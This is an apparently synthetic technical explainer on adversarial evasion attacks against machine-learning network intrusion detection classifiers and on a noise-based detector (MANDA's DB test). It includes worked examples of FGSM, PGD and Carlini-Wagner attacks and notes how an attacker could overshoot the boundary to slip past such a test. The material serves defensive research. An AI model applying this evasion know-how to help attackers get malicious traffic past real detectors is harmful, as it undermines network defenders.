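# Detecting adversarial traffic near the decision boundary of intrusion detection classifiers

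## Intrusion detection classifiers and adversarial traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Many such systems compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns from known attacks. Signatures cause few false alarms, as Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, but they miss any attack that nobody has catalogued, and experts have to keep them current. Other systems model normal behaviour and alert on departures from it, which catches some new attacks but causes more false alarms. Machine learning came into the field largely to reduce the reliance on expert rules. This led to intrusion detection classifiers, which are trained models that label network traffic as benign or as a type of attack.

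An attacker can often get an intrusion detection classifier to label malicious traffic "benign" by making small, well-chosen changes that leave the attack working. An input altered on purpose to get the wrong label is an adversarial example. An input that nobody has altered to fool the classifier is a clean input, whether it is benign or malicious. Attackers usually want to change as little as possible, so adversarial examples tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where the label flips. Some defenders therefore put a near-boundary test in front of the classifier to flag any input that appears to lie close to that boundary.

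### From packets to a label

Suppose a machine launches a denial-of-service attack, flooding a web server with connections to make it unusable. *MANDA*, a paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues on detecting adversarial examples in network traffic, describes a monitor behind the firewall that reads the packets without interfering with them, and a feature extractor that turns them into a fixed-length list of numbers. For one common dataset, the extractor is CICFlowMeter, a program that groups packets into flows (roughly, conversations between two machines) by time, addresses, ports and protocol. It describes each flow with 78 features. These have very different units, so researchers usually rescale each one, often to run from 0 to 1.

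The classifier $F$ takes this vector $x$ and returns one confidence per class, with the confidences adding up to 1. The flood might get 0.82 for malicious and 0.18 for benign. The class with the largest confidence becomes the label, and a malicious label triggers an alert to a management server.

Between the inputs that get one label and the inputs that get the other, the confidences tie. Wang and colleagues define the decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of inputs where that happens:

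$$D_{ij} = \{x : F(x)[i] = F(x)[j]\}$$

With two classes, both confidences equal 0.5 there. With more classes, every pair has its own boundary.

As a simple example with invented numbers, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two rescaled features of a flow, and let a classifier compute the score $s = 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 3.5$ and turn it into a confidence in "malicious" with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The boundary is then the straight line $4x_1 + 3x_2 = 3.5$, with malicious flows above it and benign flows below. The flood sits at (0.8, 0.6). Its score is 1.5, which gives the confidence of 0.82, and its distance from the line is $1.5/\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 0.3$. A neural network's boundary is curved, and with 78 features it is a surface that can't be drawn. The definition still applies, but this distance formula doesn't, so a near-boundary test has to estimate closeness indirectly.

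### Changing packets to change features

The attacker can change the feature vector only indirectly, by sending different packets (longer ones, say, or ones with longer gaps between them) from which the extractor computes new values. Researchers call the real packets the problem space and the numbers given to the classifier the feature space.

The extractor easily turns packets into features, but turning features back into packets is hard because the mapping is, as Wang and colleagues put it, neither invertible nor differentiable. Many different packet sequences share the same averages, and some feature vectors match no possible traffic. Some features are also categorical, such as whether a flow uses TCP or UDP, so there is no small step between their values.

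Features also change together. Longer gaps between packets raise the average gap, lengthen the connection and lower the bytes per second, whether or not the attacker wants all three. Pierazzi and colleagues named these unintended changes side-effect features. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises the four kinds of constraint they place on a real attack: it must use only available transformations, preserve what the traffic does, survive preprocessing and produce a plausible result.

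Wang and colleagues applied similar constraints to their own attacks. They froze the features that traffic needs to function, kept every value within its valid range, limited how far each feature could move, and changed correlated features consistently. On NSL-KDD, the strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.64% to zero without the constraints, but only to 42.68% when they were applied and no feature could move more than 5% of its range. On CICIDS2017 the constraints hardly helped, since the same attack succeeded every time even at a limit of 1%. Success rates in feature space therefore overstate the real danger by an amount that varies widely between datasets. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an example that meets all their constraints may still be invalid traffic.

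Many studies skip such rules and attack the rescaled features directly. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) defends this practice by arguing that changes of up to 0.1 on the normalised scale are modest and that an attacker could plausibly make them. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, runs similar tests but treats the results as a weakness of the model and does not claim that every altered flow could exist. Nassiri's interpretation seems safer. If the scale for duration runs from zero to two minutes, 0.1 is twelve seconds, which is an enormous change to a flow that lasts a few milliseconds.

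### The named attacks

Most of the standard attacks come from research on image classifiers. One family limits how much an input can change and maximizes the classifier's error within that limit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce, and moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss:

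$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Small changes to each feature are enough because their effects on the score add up. In the two-feature example, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.214 to lower the score by 1.5 and reach the decision boundary. With 121 features of the same average weight, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0035 would lower the score by the same amount.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one so that no feature differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same iteration, called projected gradient descent (PGD), as a general search for the highest loss within an allowed set, and restart it from many random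 points. Wang and colleagues treat BIM and PGD as essentially one attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD all need the model's gradients, which in practice means its architecture and weights. None minimises the size of the change, so they can produce examples well past the decision boundary.

The remaining attacks reverse the problem and look for a small change that causes the classifier to assign the wrong label. An attack that makes the smallest such change is called a minimum-distance attack.

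- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps down the number of features it touches. It works out how each output responds to each input and alters the features that most favour the wrong class. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reached 97.10% success on handwritten digits while altering 4.02% of the features on average. The attack needs the architecture and weights but not the training data.
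- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), minimises straight-line distance. It treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps towards it, and repeats until the label flips. It too needs gradients.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises squared distance plus a penalty that shrinks as the wrong class gains on the others. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave the penalty a setting $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ it stops falling once the wrong class draws level; a larger $\kappa$ rewards the attack for going on until the wrong class leads by that margin, which makes it a high-confidence attack. CW requires full access to the model.
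- HopSkipJump needs only the labels that the classifier returns. It sends queries and uses the answers to search for a change that crosses the boundary, as Alatawi (2026) describes in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*.

What counts as a small change depends on how one measures it. For the flood at (0.8, 0.6), three measures give three different nearest points on the line:

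| Measure of change | Attack that uses it | Point reached | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | DeepFool, CW | (0.560, 0.420) | 0.30 in all |
| Largest change to any feature | FGSM, BIM, PGD | (0.586, 0.386) | 0.214 in each |
| Number of features changed | JSMA | (0.425, 0.600) | 0.375 in one |

### What the attacker knows

Wang and colleagues distinguish three attackers. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, a gray-box attacker knows only the architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither, though the last two can query the classifier. Papernot and colleagues add weaker attackers, the weakest of whom sees input-output pairs but cannot choose the inputs. The meaning of "gray-box" varies between papers. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment* it describes an attacker who has similar data but no direct access to the target, while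 in an attack by Han and colleagues, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews, it describes one who knows the feature extractor but not the model.

An attacker without the target model's weights can still use gradient attacks by training a surrogate model, crafting adversarial examples against it, and sending them to the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs.

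An attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector in front of it. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to the classifier but only black-box access to the detector. An attacker who knows all the classifier's weights but does not know that the detector tests for traffic near the decision boundary has no reason to move traffic further than just across that boundary. Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence, and Ennaji and colleagues found that research on intrusion detection had only partly addressed them. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew about each system.

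### Measuring a detector

"Detection" here refers to two tasks whose errors are easy to confuse. The classifier detects malicious traffic, while the detector in front of it checks for tampering. The detector should pass an unaltered denial-of-service flow to the classifier, which should flag it as malicious.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 adversarial examples and 1,000 clean inputs (again, invented numbers):

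| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 900 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 |

The detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Its true-positive rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, is 90% here, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags, is 5%. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean inputs, which fixes the false-positive rate at about 5%. A lower threshold would catch more adversarial examples but also flag more clean inputs.

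AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial example scores above a random clean input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three adversarial examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the adversarial example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs and the AUC is 0.89.

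A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at a low false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Feinman and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.90 against FGSM on NSL-KDD. The earlier method caught 12.6% of the adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 96.6% at a rate of 15%. The higher detection rate is useless to anyone who can't accept flagging 15% of clean traffic.

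### The datasets, and how the classifiers fare now

Four public datasets recur in this research: NSL-KDD (2009), UNSW-NB15 (2015), CICIDS2017 (2017) and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (2018). NSL-KDD is a revision of data from a 1999 competition. It has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, each with 41 entries that become 121 numerical features, and its test set includes 14 sub-categories of attack that are missing from the training set. After cleaning, Wang and colleagues' copy of CICIDS2017 had 2,416,775 flows, covering benign traffic and 12 kinds of attack. None of the four datasets is recent, and they have known faults, but researchers keep using them. Nassiri's 2026 experiments, for example, include CICIDS2017.

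Alatawi's recent preprint tests how well the classifiers withstand adversarial traffic, using about 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that merges several earlier datasets into one format. Alatawi trained fifteen classifiers and used eight attacks to craft adversarial examples against one of them, a neural network. These examples were then tested on all the baseline models. Those made with PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. Tree-based models were also vulnerable, even though they have no gradients for an attack to follow. A random forest that had caught 97% of attack flows caught 65% once the test set included adversarial ones.

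Averaged over all fifteen models, the share of attack flows caught fell from 0.87 to 0.67. This drop understates the effect of the adversarial changes, because only about 47% of the attack flows in the second test were adversarial and the rest were clean. If the classifiers still caught 87% of the clean ones, they must have missed roughly 55% of the adversarial ones. This is close to the average success rate of 0.56 in the body of the paper rather than the 0.41 in its abstract, so 0.56 is probably correct. However, Alatawi measured this rate in feature space, by altering rescaled features without protocol constraints, and the same attacks would probably succeed less often on live traffic.

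## Why altered traffic ends near the boundary, and when it does not

A near-boundary test can work only if adversarial traffic ends up close to the decision boundary. The usual reason to expect this is that changing the traffic has drawbacks for the attacker. Padding packets uses bandwidth, and slowing down a flood weakens it. An attacker who wants to minimize these drawbacks will stop making changes as soon as the label flips, which leaves the altered flow just across the boundary.

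### The cheapest change that works

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave an early formal version of this argument, mainly with spam filters in mind. Their attacker starts from an ideal input $x^a$, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it makes the email sell less. The main cost function they study multiplies each change by a price $a_i$ and adds up the results:

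$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - x_i^a|$$

The attacker wants to make the smallest change that gets the traffic labeled benign. With continuous features, the altered input has to lie on the boundary. If it were further inside the benign region, the attacker could undo a little of the change and still get the benign label.

This reasoning holds only if the attacker prefers smaller changes to the traffic, the features can vary in small steps, and the attacker knows where the label flips. Lowd and Meek mention the extreme case in which the attacker has no preference among inputs. Every input labelled benign is then equally good, so the attacker has no reason to stay near the boundary.

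Suppose a classifier computes the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ and labels a flow malicious when the score is positive. A malicious flow at (4, 2) has a score of 10, so its distance from the boundary is $10/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 2$. The nearest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4), and an attack that minimises straight-line distance ends there.

Lowd and Meek's cost function leads to a different point on the same line. They show that with a linear classifier and continuous features, the attacker should change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because lowering the score by the same amount through any other feature would cost more. If $x_2$ costs twice as much to change as $x_1$, the attacker changes only $x_1$ and ends at (0.67, 2). A near-boundary test therefore doesn't require the attacker's cost function, which affects only where on the boundary the flow ends.

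### Going past the boundary on purpose

Stopping at the boundary may be cheap, but it is also fragile. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, point out that a defender can defeat an attack that only just crosses by moving the decision threshold slightly. They think the attacker does better to fix a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ from the original and make the score as low as possible within it:

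$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max}$$

The attacker can now change the flow only up to a fixed limit, and has a reason to use all of it. In the example, a straight-line distance limit of 2.5 lets the attacker move the flow to (2.5, 0), which is 0.5 past the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues tested evasion on malicious PDF files, where the features were keyword counts and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every file past a linear classifier. They tested limits of up to 50 additions, so an attacker with the highest limit could have used most of them to move a file further into the region classified as benign.

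The attack's objective can also include a term that favours regions where legitimate samples are dense. This term steers the attack away from regions with little training data, where the classifier's score is unreliable. It makes the altered file resemble legitimate ones, but usually requires more changes. In the experiments, the term helped a great deal against neural networks, because their score was often so flat around the malicious files that an attack following only the slope made no progress.

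The CW attack can produce either kind of adversarial example. Let $t$ be the label that the attacker wants and let $Z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, the raw score that the classifier later converts into a confidence. The straight-line version of CW solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

while keeping every feature within its valid range. The inner difference is negative once $t$ is ahead, and the $-\kappa$ keeps the penalty from falling any further when that lead reaches $\kappa$.

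If $f$ in the example is the malicious logit minus the benign logit, the penalty is $\max(f(x'), -\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0$, the flow stops at (2.8, 0.4), exactly on the boundary. With $\kappa = 2.5$, it ends at (2.5, 0), where the classifier is 92% confident that the flow is benign. For a linear score, the distance past the boundary is $\kappa$ divided by the length of the weight vector, which is $\kappa/5$ here.

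The attack reaches that depth only if the constant $c$ is large enough. In this example, $c$ must be at least 0.8 for the flow to reach the boundary and at least 1.0 for it to reach the full depth for $\kappa = 2.5$. With a value in between, the flow crosses the boundary but stops short of the full depth.

Because $\kappa$ is a difference between logits, the same value can move traffic different distances past the boundary on different classifiers. Doubling all the weights and the threshold in the example would leave the boundary where it is, but $\kappa = 2.5$ would then take the flow only 0.25 past it. If a paper reports that a detector withstands attacks up to some $\kappa$, readers can therefore infer little about distance unless the paper also describes the classifier.

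*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used $\kappa = 0$ for its main attacks, making them minimum-distance attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that any slight further change to an example produced by such an attack may undo the misclassification.

On a network, those further changes happen by themselves. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) attacked an intrusion detection classifier that reads a flow packet by packet and uses the gaps between packets as features. The network between attacker and victim adds noise to those gaps, so a flow left exactly on the boundary could arrive on the attack side. They therefore set CW's margin to 0.2 in the logit, or 55% benign confidence. This is still very close to the boundary and would put the flow in the example only 0.04 past it.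 Timing noise therefore gives attackers a reason to overshoot even if they don't know about near-boundary tests, though perhaps not by much.

### What traffic constraints do to the end point

Suppose $x_2$ in the example describes something the attack needs, so the attacker can't change it. The attacker must then lower $x_1$ alone, by 3.33 to 0.67. This change is two-thirds larger than before, but the flow still ends exactly on the boundary. Fixed features make evasion require a larger change, but they don't affect how easy it is to detect by closeness to the boundary.

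Now suppose that $x_1$ must also be a whole number, like a count of packets. At $x_1 = 1$ the score is 1 and the flow is still malicious, so the attacker has to lower $x_1$ to 0. The score there is −2, which puts the flow 0.4 past the boundary, even though the attacker only wanted to cross it.

How close to the boundary an attacker can stop depends on how far each change moves the flow. Adding or removing one packet in a flow of thousands barely changes a rescaled feature, so the attacker can stop almost exactly at the boundary. Changing a yes-or-no feature moves it across its whole range at once, which may carry the flow well past the boundary. Adversarial examples that rely on such features could be harder for a near-boundary test to catch, although Wang and colleagues' attacks avoid this problem by leaving categorical features unchanged.

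Rounding can also push an example back across the decision boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* treats pixel values as continuous during the attack, then rounds them to whole numbers. Rounding rarely affected the success of FGSM with changes of 10%. CW's changes were small enough for rounding to matter, so Carlini and Wagner searched over whole-number values to repair the result when needed.

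Some constraints allow change in one direction only. Hartl and colleagues did not let packets shrink, since a smaller packet carries less information, or let the gaps between packets get shorter, since that could require impossible transmission speeds. They also allowed changes only to packets the attacker sends, except in botnet and backdoor traffic. If both features in the example could only rise, the score could only rise too, so no change could evade detection. Something like this may have happened with port scans through a firewall, where the classifier's detection rate never fell below 66%. Overall, though, the researchers could successfully alter about 80% of attack samples at distances they considered acceptable.

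Features also constrain one another. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) notes that packets have to obey the TCP/IP protocol. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples made with PGD broke rules of this kind, which were learned from network intrusion and phishing data. Moving the examples to valid inputs restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one of the domains, so some examples must have gone back across the boundary. They may have been just past it, but the result doesn't include distances, and a large repair could also have brought back examples from far beyond it.

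### Attacks that overshoot

FGSM and PGD don't minimize the change, so how far they overshoot the boundary depends on the limit $\varepsilon$ that the researcher sets in advance. In the example, an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 1.43$ would just reach the boundary. If the researcher uses $\varepsilon = 2$ for the whole dataset, the flow moves to (2, 0), which is 0.8 past the boundary. Another malicious flow at (3, 2), which starts 1.4 from the boundary, moves to (1, 0), which is 1.4 past it. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the flows that needed the smallest change end up deepest in the benign region. PGD ends at the same points here because the classifier is linear.

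Evidence from image classifiers fits this. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) found that attacks that minimise straight-line distance produce images on which the loss is unusually sensitive to small changes, as one would expect near a boundary. Images from attacks that limit only the largest change to any pixel did not differ clearly from clean images on this measure, and the paper cites earlier work in which such images usually lay far from the boundary. On network traffic, Wang and colleagues' near-boundary test likewise did worse against FGSM than against CW.

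An attacker may also overshoot because they do not know where the boundary is. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that many published attacks assume the attacker knows far too much. The intrusion detection system is one of the best-protected parts of a network, and if it comes from an outside vendor, even the organisation that uses it may know little about the model inside. An attacker who builds a surrogate can find the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's boundary, but the real boundary will be somewhere else. A flow that stops just across the surrogate's boundary might fall short of the real one or go well past it, so it is sensible for the attacker to leave a margin.

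Attackers who want to disguise traffic in bulk have even less reason to be precise. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* introduces an attack that computes one change and applies it to many inputs. A change large enough for the difficult flows will be larger than the easy ones need, so many of the easy ones will probably land well inside the benign region. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) makes the similar point that attackers who launch indiscriminate attacks won't bother to look for a near-optimal evasion.

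I think the weakest part of the argument that altered network traffic ends near the boundary is the assumption that attackers make the smallest possible change. Researchers look for that change because it measures how robust a classifier is, but a criminal only needs the traffic to get through and can alter it more than necessary.

### Distance depends on scale, and clean traffic can be close too

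Distance to the boundary also depends on the units. If someone records $x_2$ in units a tenth of the size, its value in the example becomes 20 and its weight becomes 0.4. The traffic and the classifier's decisions stay the same, but the distance grows from 2 to 3.3. In the original units, the nearest boundary point moves from (2.8, 0.4) to about (0.73, 1.96). Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't make equal changes equally easy for the attacker.

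Having several classes adds another difficulty, because some pairs of classes are farther apart than others. Wang and colleagues imagine two inputs that are each 0.8 from their nearest boundary. If the classes on either side of the boundary are typically 1 apart for the first input and 100 apart for the second, the first is relatively far from its boundary and the second is very close. A single cutoff for closeness will misjudge one of them.

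A near-boundary test also needs clean traffic to stay away from the boundary. Wang and colleagues say that very few correctly classified clean inputs lie near it. They attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and say their experiments support the claim. The claim doesn't cover misclassified inputs, and their NSL-KDD classifier got about 9% of clean test records wrong. Some malicious traffic may also be naturally close to the boundary. Hartl and colleagues suggest that SQL injection, which sends database commands through a website's input fields, looks more like benign traffic than denial-of-service attacks do. If so, a near-boundary test would tend to mistake unaltered SQL injection for altered traffic.

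### Proposition 1

Wang and colleagues state their own case for closeness as a proposition about manifolds. A manifold here is the region of feature space in which the genuine samples of one class lie. Proposition 1 has four conditions:

1. The malicious and benign manifolds are not fully separable, but most samples are still distinguishable.
2. The classifier has "optimized accuracy".
3. The original is a clean input that the classifier labels correctly, and the altered version gets the other label.
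4. The altered version keeps the essential property of its true class, so a malicious flow is still malicious.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the altered input is very close to the decision boundary with high probability. They give no proof and don't quantify "very close" or "high probability".

A successful attack changes the label by definition, but the other conditions are assumptions. Whether the manifolds overlap depends on the dataset and the features. One can measure a classifier's accuracy, but it is hard to show that it is the best achievable. The most important assumption is that altered traffic stays malicious. Wang and colleagues say their experiments confirm this. Those experiments can show that altered records still resemble malicious ones in feature space, which is weaker than showing that the altered flow would still bring down a server.

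The four conditions also don't limit the size of the change, so a high-confidence attack could meet them all and still end far from the boundary. In their discussion of adaptive attacks, Wang and colleagues expect confident adversarial examples to keep their original properties but lie far from the boundary. The proposition therefore seems to need a fifth condition, that the attacker keeps the change small.

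The overlap between the malicious and benign manifolds also causes trouble for the detector. If the two kinds of traffic are hard to separate, an altered flow doesn't have to move far to change its label, so one would expect it to be near the boundary. But clean traffic in the overlap would be near the boundary for the same reason.

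## Measuring closeness by adding random noise

A defender can estimate how close an input is to the decision boundary by adding a little random noise to many copies of it and recording how much the classifier's output changes. If the noise often changes the label, the boundary must be nearby.

The best-documented near-boundary test for network traffic measures closeness by adding random noise. Wang and colleagues call it DB, for "decision boundary". It is one half of MANDA, a detector they presented at the INFOCOM conference in 2021 and extended in a journal version in 2023. The other half checks whether the classifier's label agrees with the manifold on which the input seems to lie. They also ran DB alone, which shows how well closeness works without other evidence.

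### How the score works

To test an input $x$, DB takes four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of $x$ and adds to every feature of every copy a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. It runs the copies through the classifier, which returns a vector of confidences $p_i$ for each copy.
3. It computes a score from how much these vectors differ:

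$$\text{score}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|p_i\| - \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \right\|$$

4. It flags $x$ if the score exceeds a threshold.

The first term is the average length of the confidence vectors, and the second is the length of their average. The second term is smaller when the vectors point in different directions, because they partly cancel when averaged. If two copies return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each vector has length 0.906, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707, so the score is about 0.20. If both copies return (0.9, 0.1), the two terms are equal and the score is 0. With two classes, the highest possible score is about 0.29, when half the copies return (1, 0) and half return (0, 1).

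Setting up DB alone requires a classifier and some clean traffic but no adversarial examples, because the threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores. It also requires values for $N$ and $\sigma$, but neither version of the paper gives the values used in the experiments.

### From noise to distance

Suppose the boundary is flat near the input and lies at distance $d$. The noise moves each copy in a random direction, but only movement perpendicular to the boundary can take it across. Because the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, its perpendicular part is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the boundary's angle. A copy crosses if that part exceeds $d$ in the right direction, so

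$$P(\text{flip}) = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. If the classifier is always fully confident and a share $q$ of the copies flips, the score is $1 - \sqrt{(1-q)^2 + q^2}$. This gives:

| Distance to the boundary | Share of copies that flip | Score with full confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.29 |
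| $\sigma$ | 15.9% | 0.14 |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 0.02 |

For the earlier classifier, with score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, and noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a minimum-distance attack leaves the flow on the boundary, where half its noisy copies flip. The FGSM step put the flow 0.8 past the boundary, where 5.5% of copies flip. The unaltered malicious flow is at distance 2, where about one copy in 30,000 flips.

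So $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. Almost no copies flip when an input is much farther than $2\sigma$ from the boundary, so DB barely distinguishes an input at $4\sigma$ from one at $40\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is too small, adversarial examples that overshoot slightly look as safe as clean inputs. If it is too large, copies of clean inputs start to flip as well.

More copies make the estimate steadier but require more runs of the classifier for every flow. For an input $2\sigma$ from the boundary, the chance that no copy flips is 79% with ten copies and 10% with a hundred.

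The flip probability doesn't depend on the number of features, but the total movement does. With 121 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical copy moves about 1.1 in total, but only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. An attack can cross the boundary with a much smaller total change because it can put most of that change in the direction of the boundary.

Some of the copies will also be impossible as real traffic. NSL-KDD categories such as the protocol are encoded as columns of zeros and ones, and DB adds noise to the whole vector, so a copy might be 0.9 TCP and 0.2 UDP. Wang and colleagues' attacks don't change those columns, but their detector relies partly on how the classifier responds to these impossible flows, and the classifier's training doesn't guarantee a sensible response.

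### Variation is not the same as distance

The score measures how much the confidences vary, and distance from the boundary affects it only indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe it as the variance of the confidences, though it isn't strictly a variance. An input can lie exactly on the boundary and still score 0. If the classifier is equally unsure about the whole neighbourhood, every noisy copy returns (0.5, 0.5), so the confidences don't vary and DB doesn't flag the input.

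The score also depends on how steeply the classifier's confidence changes. In the example classifier, with logistic confidences and $\sigma = 0.1$, a flow on the boundary scores about 0.02. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten leaves the boundary in place but raises that flow's score to about 0.21. Half the noisy copies cross the boundary in both cases, but with the smaller weights, crossing barely changes the confidence.

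If the classifier's slope varies along the boundary, an attacker's flow might cross at a gentle stretch and score lower than clean traffic near a steep one. A slope that is gentle everywhere would cause little trouble, because clean inputs would score lower too and the threshold would drop with them. Counting how many copies change label would avoid the problem of varying slopes, but it would lose information about how much the confidences moved.

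### Attack strength on NSL-KDD

The tests use a small classifier with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. On NSL-KDD, it only separates denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic, but Wang and colleagues report similar results for the other three attack categories. They altered only records that the classifier had labelled correctly, making malicious records look benign and benign records look malicious. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under different limits on how much each feature could change, as a share of that feature's range.

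| Limit per feature | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.64% | 90.64% | 90.64% |
| 1% | 84.48% | 83.84% | 77.02% |
| 2.5% | 71.10% | 64.05% | 52.61% |
| 5% | 64.27% | 59.48% | 42.68% |
| 7.5% | 60.09% | 55.95% | 37.47% |
| 10% | 56.63% | 52.79% | 34.51% |
| Unconstrained | 2.42% | 0.08% | 0.00% |

Wang and colleagues used the 5% limit for their detection tests. At that limit, FGSM succeeded on 29% of the records the classifier had classified correctly, BIM on 34% and CW on 53%.

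Only the journal version lists the rules on functional and correlated features, yet the NSL-KDD figures are identical in both versions. Either the rules already applied in 2021, or they were not applied in these experiments and the attacks were less realistic than the journal version suggests.

The scale of the features is also unclear. Wang and colleagues report that at the 5% limit all three attacks moved records a straight-line distance of 1.58. If all 121 features ran from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.05 each could move a record no more than 0.55. The features were probably on some other scale, so anyone repeating the test has to guess that scale as well as $\sigma$.

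### What DB catches alone

Wang and colleagues mixed the successful adversarial examples with an equal number of randomly chosen clean records and ran DB on the mixture:

| Attack | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.847 | 17% | 54% |
| BIM | 0.934 | 28% | 99% |
| CW | 0.944 | 71% | 98% |

This order is expected from the geometry, since FGSM often overshoots the boundary and CW tends to stop near it. At a 5% false positive rate, DB also caught more than the earlier detector by Feinman and colleagues, which caught 13%, 15% and 28%. But MANDA's manifold test caught at least 94% of each attack at that false positive rate, so closeness was clearly the weaker signal.

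BIM's jump from 28% to 99% means that about 70% of the BIM examples scored between the 85th and 95th percentiles of clean records. They were more sensitive to noise than most clean traffic, but less sensitive than the most sensitive 5% of it.

Misclassified clean records might explain this, since many of them probably lie near the boundary. If the random sample included them, they could have raised the threshold and let most BIM examples pass.

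The detection rates also cover only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. If DB catches 71% of the successful CW examples, about 15% of all attempted CW attacks get past both the classifier and DB, compared with about 24% for FGSM and about 25% for BIM. CW is the strongest attack on the classifier but the weakest of the three once DB is in place. An attacker who knew only that some near-boundary test was running could do better by switching from CW to a cruder method.

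### The fall on CICIDS2017

On CICIDS2017, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that also identifies the type of attack, and it was 98.2% accurate on clean traffic. They tested only malicious flows altered to look benign. With a 5% limit, FGSM succeeded 85.4% of the time, BIM 90.3% and CW every time.

DB did much worse here. Its AUC was 0.655 against both FGSM and BIM, and 0.849 against CW. To catch 95% of the adversarial examples, it would have had to flag 83% of clean traffic for FGSM or BIM, and still 19% for CW. Wang and colleagues conclude that DB isn't suitable for use alone.

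They attribute the problem to the noise, which has the same strength at every boundary. In their example, two inputs are each 0.8 from a boundary. The first input's classes are 1 apart and the second's are 100 apart, so only the second input is close to its boundary relative to the distance between its classes.

With $\sigma = 2$, the flat-boundary formula gives both inputs a flip rate of 34%, so DB would probably flag both, and the first would be a false positive. With $\sigma = 0.2$, both flip about once in 30,000 copies, so DB would miss the second. No value of $\sigma$ can separate them, because the flip rate in this formula depends only on $d$ and $\sigma$, and $d$ is the same for both.

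The natural remedy is to scale the noise to the distance between the classes. If $\sigma$ were a fifth of that distance, the first input would still almost never flip, while the second would flip 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues define this distance as the average straight-line distance between samples of one class and samples of the other.

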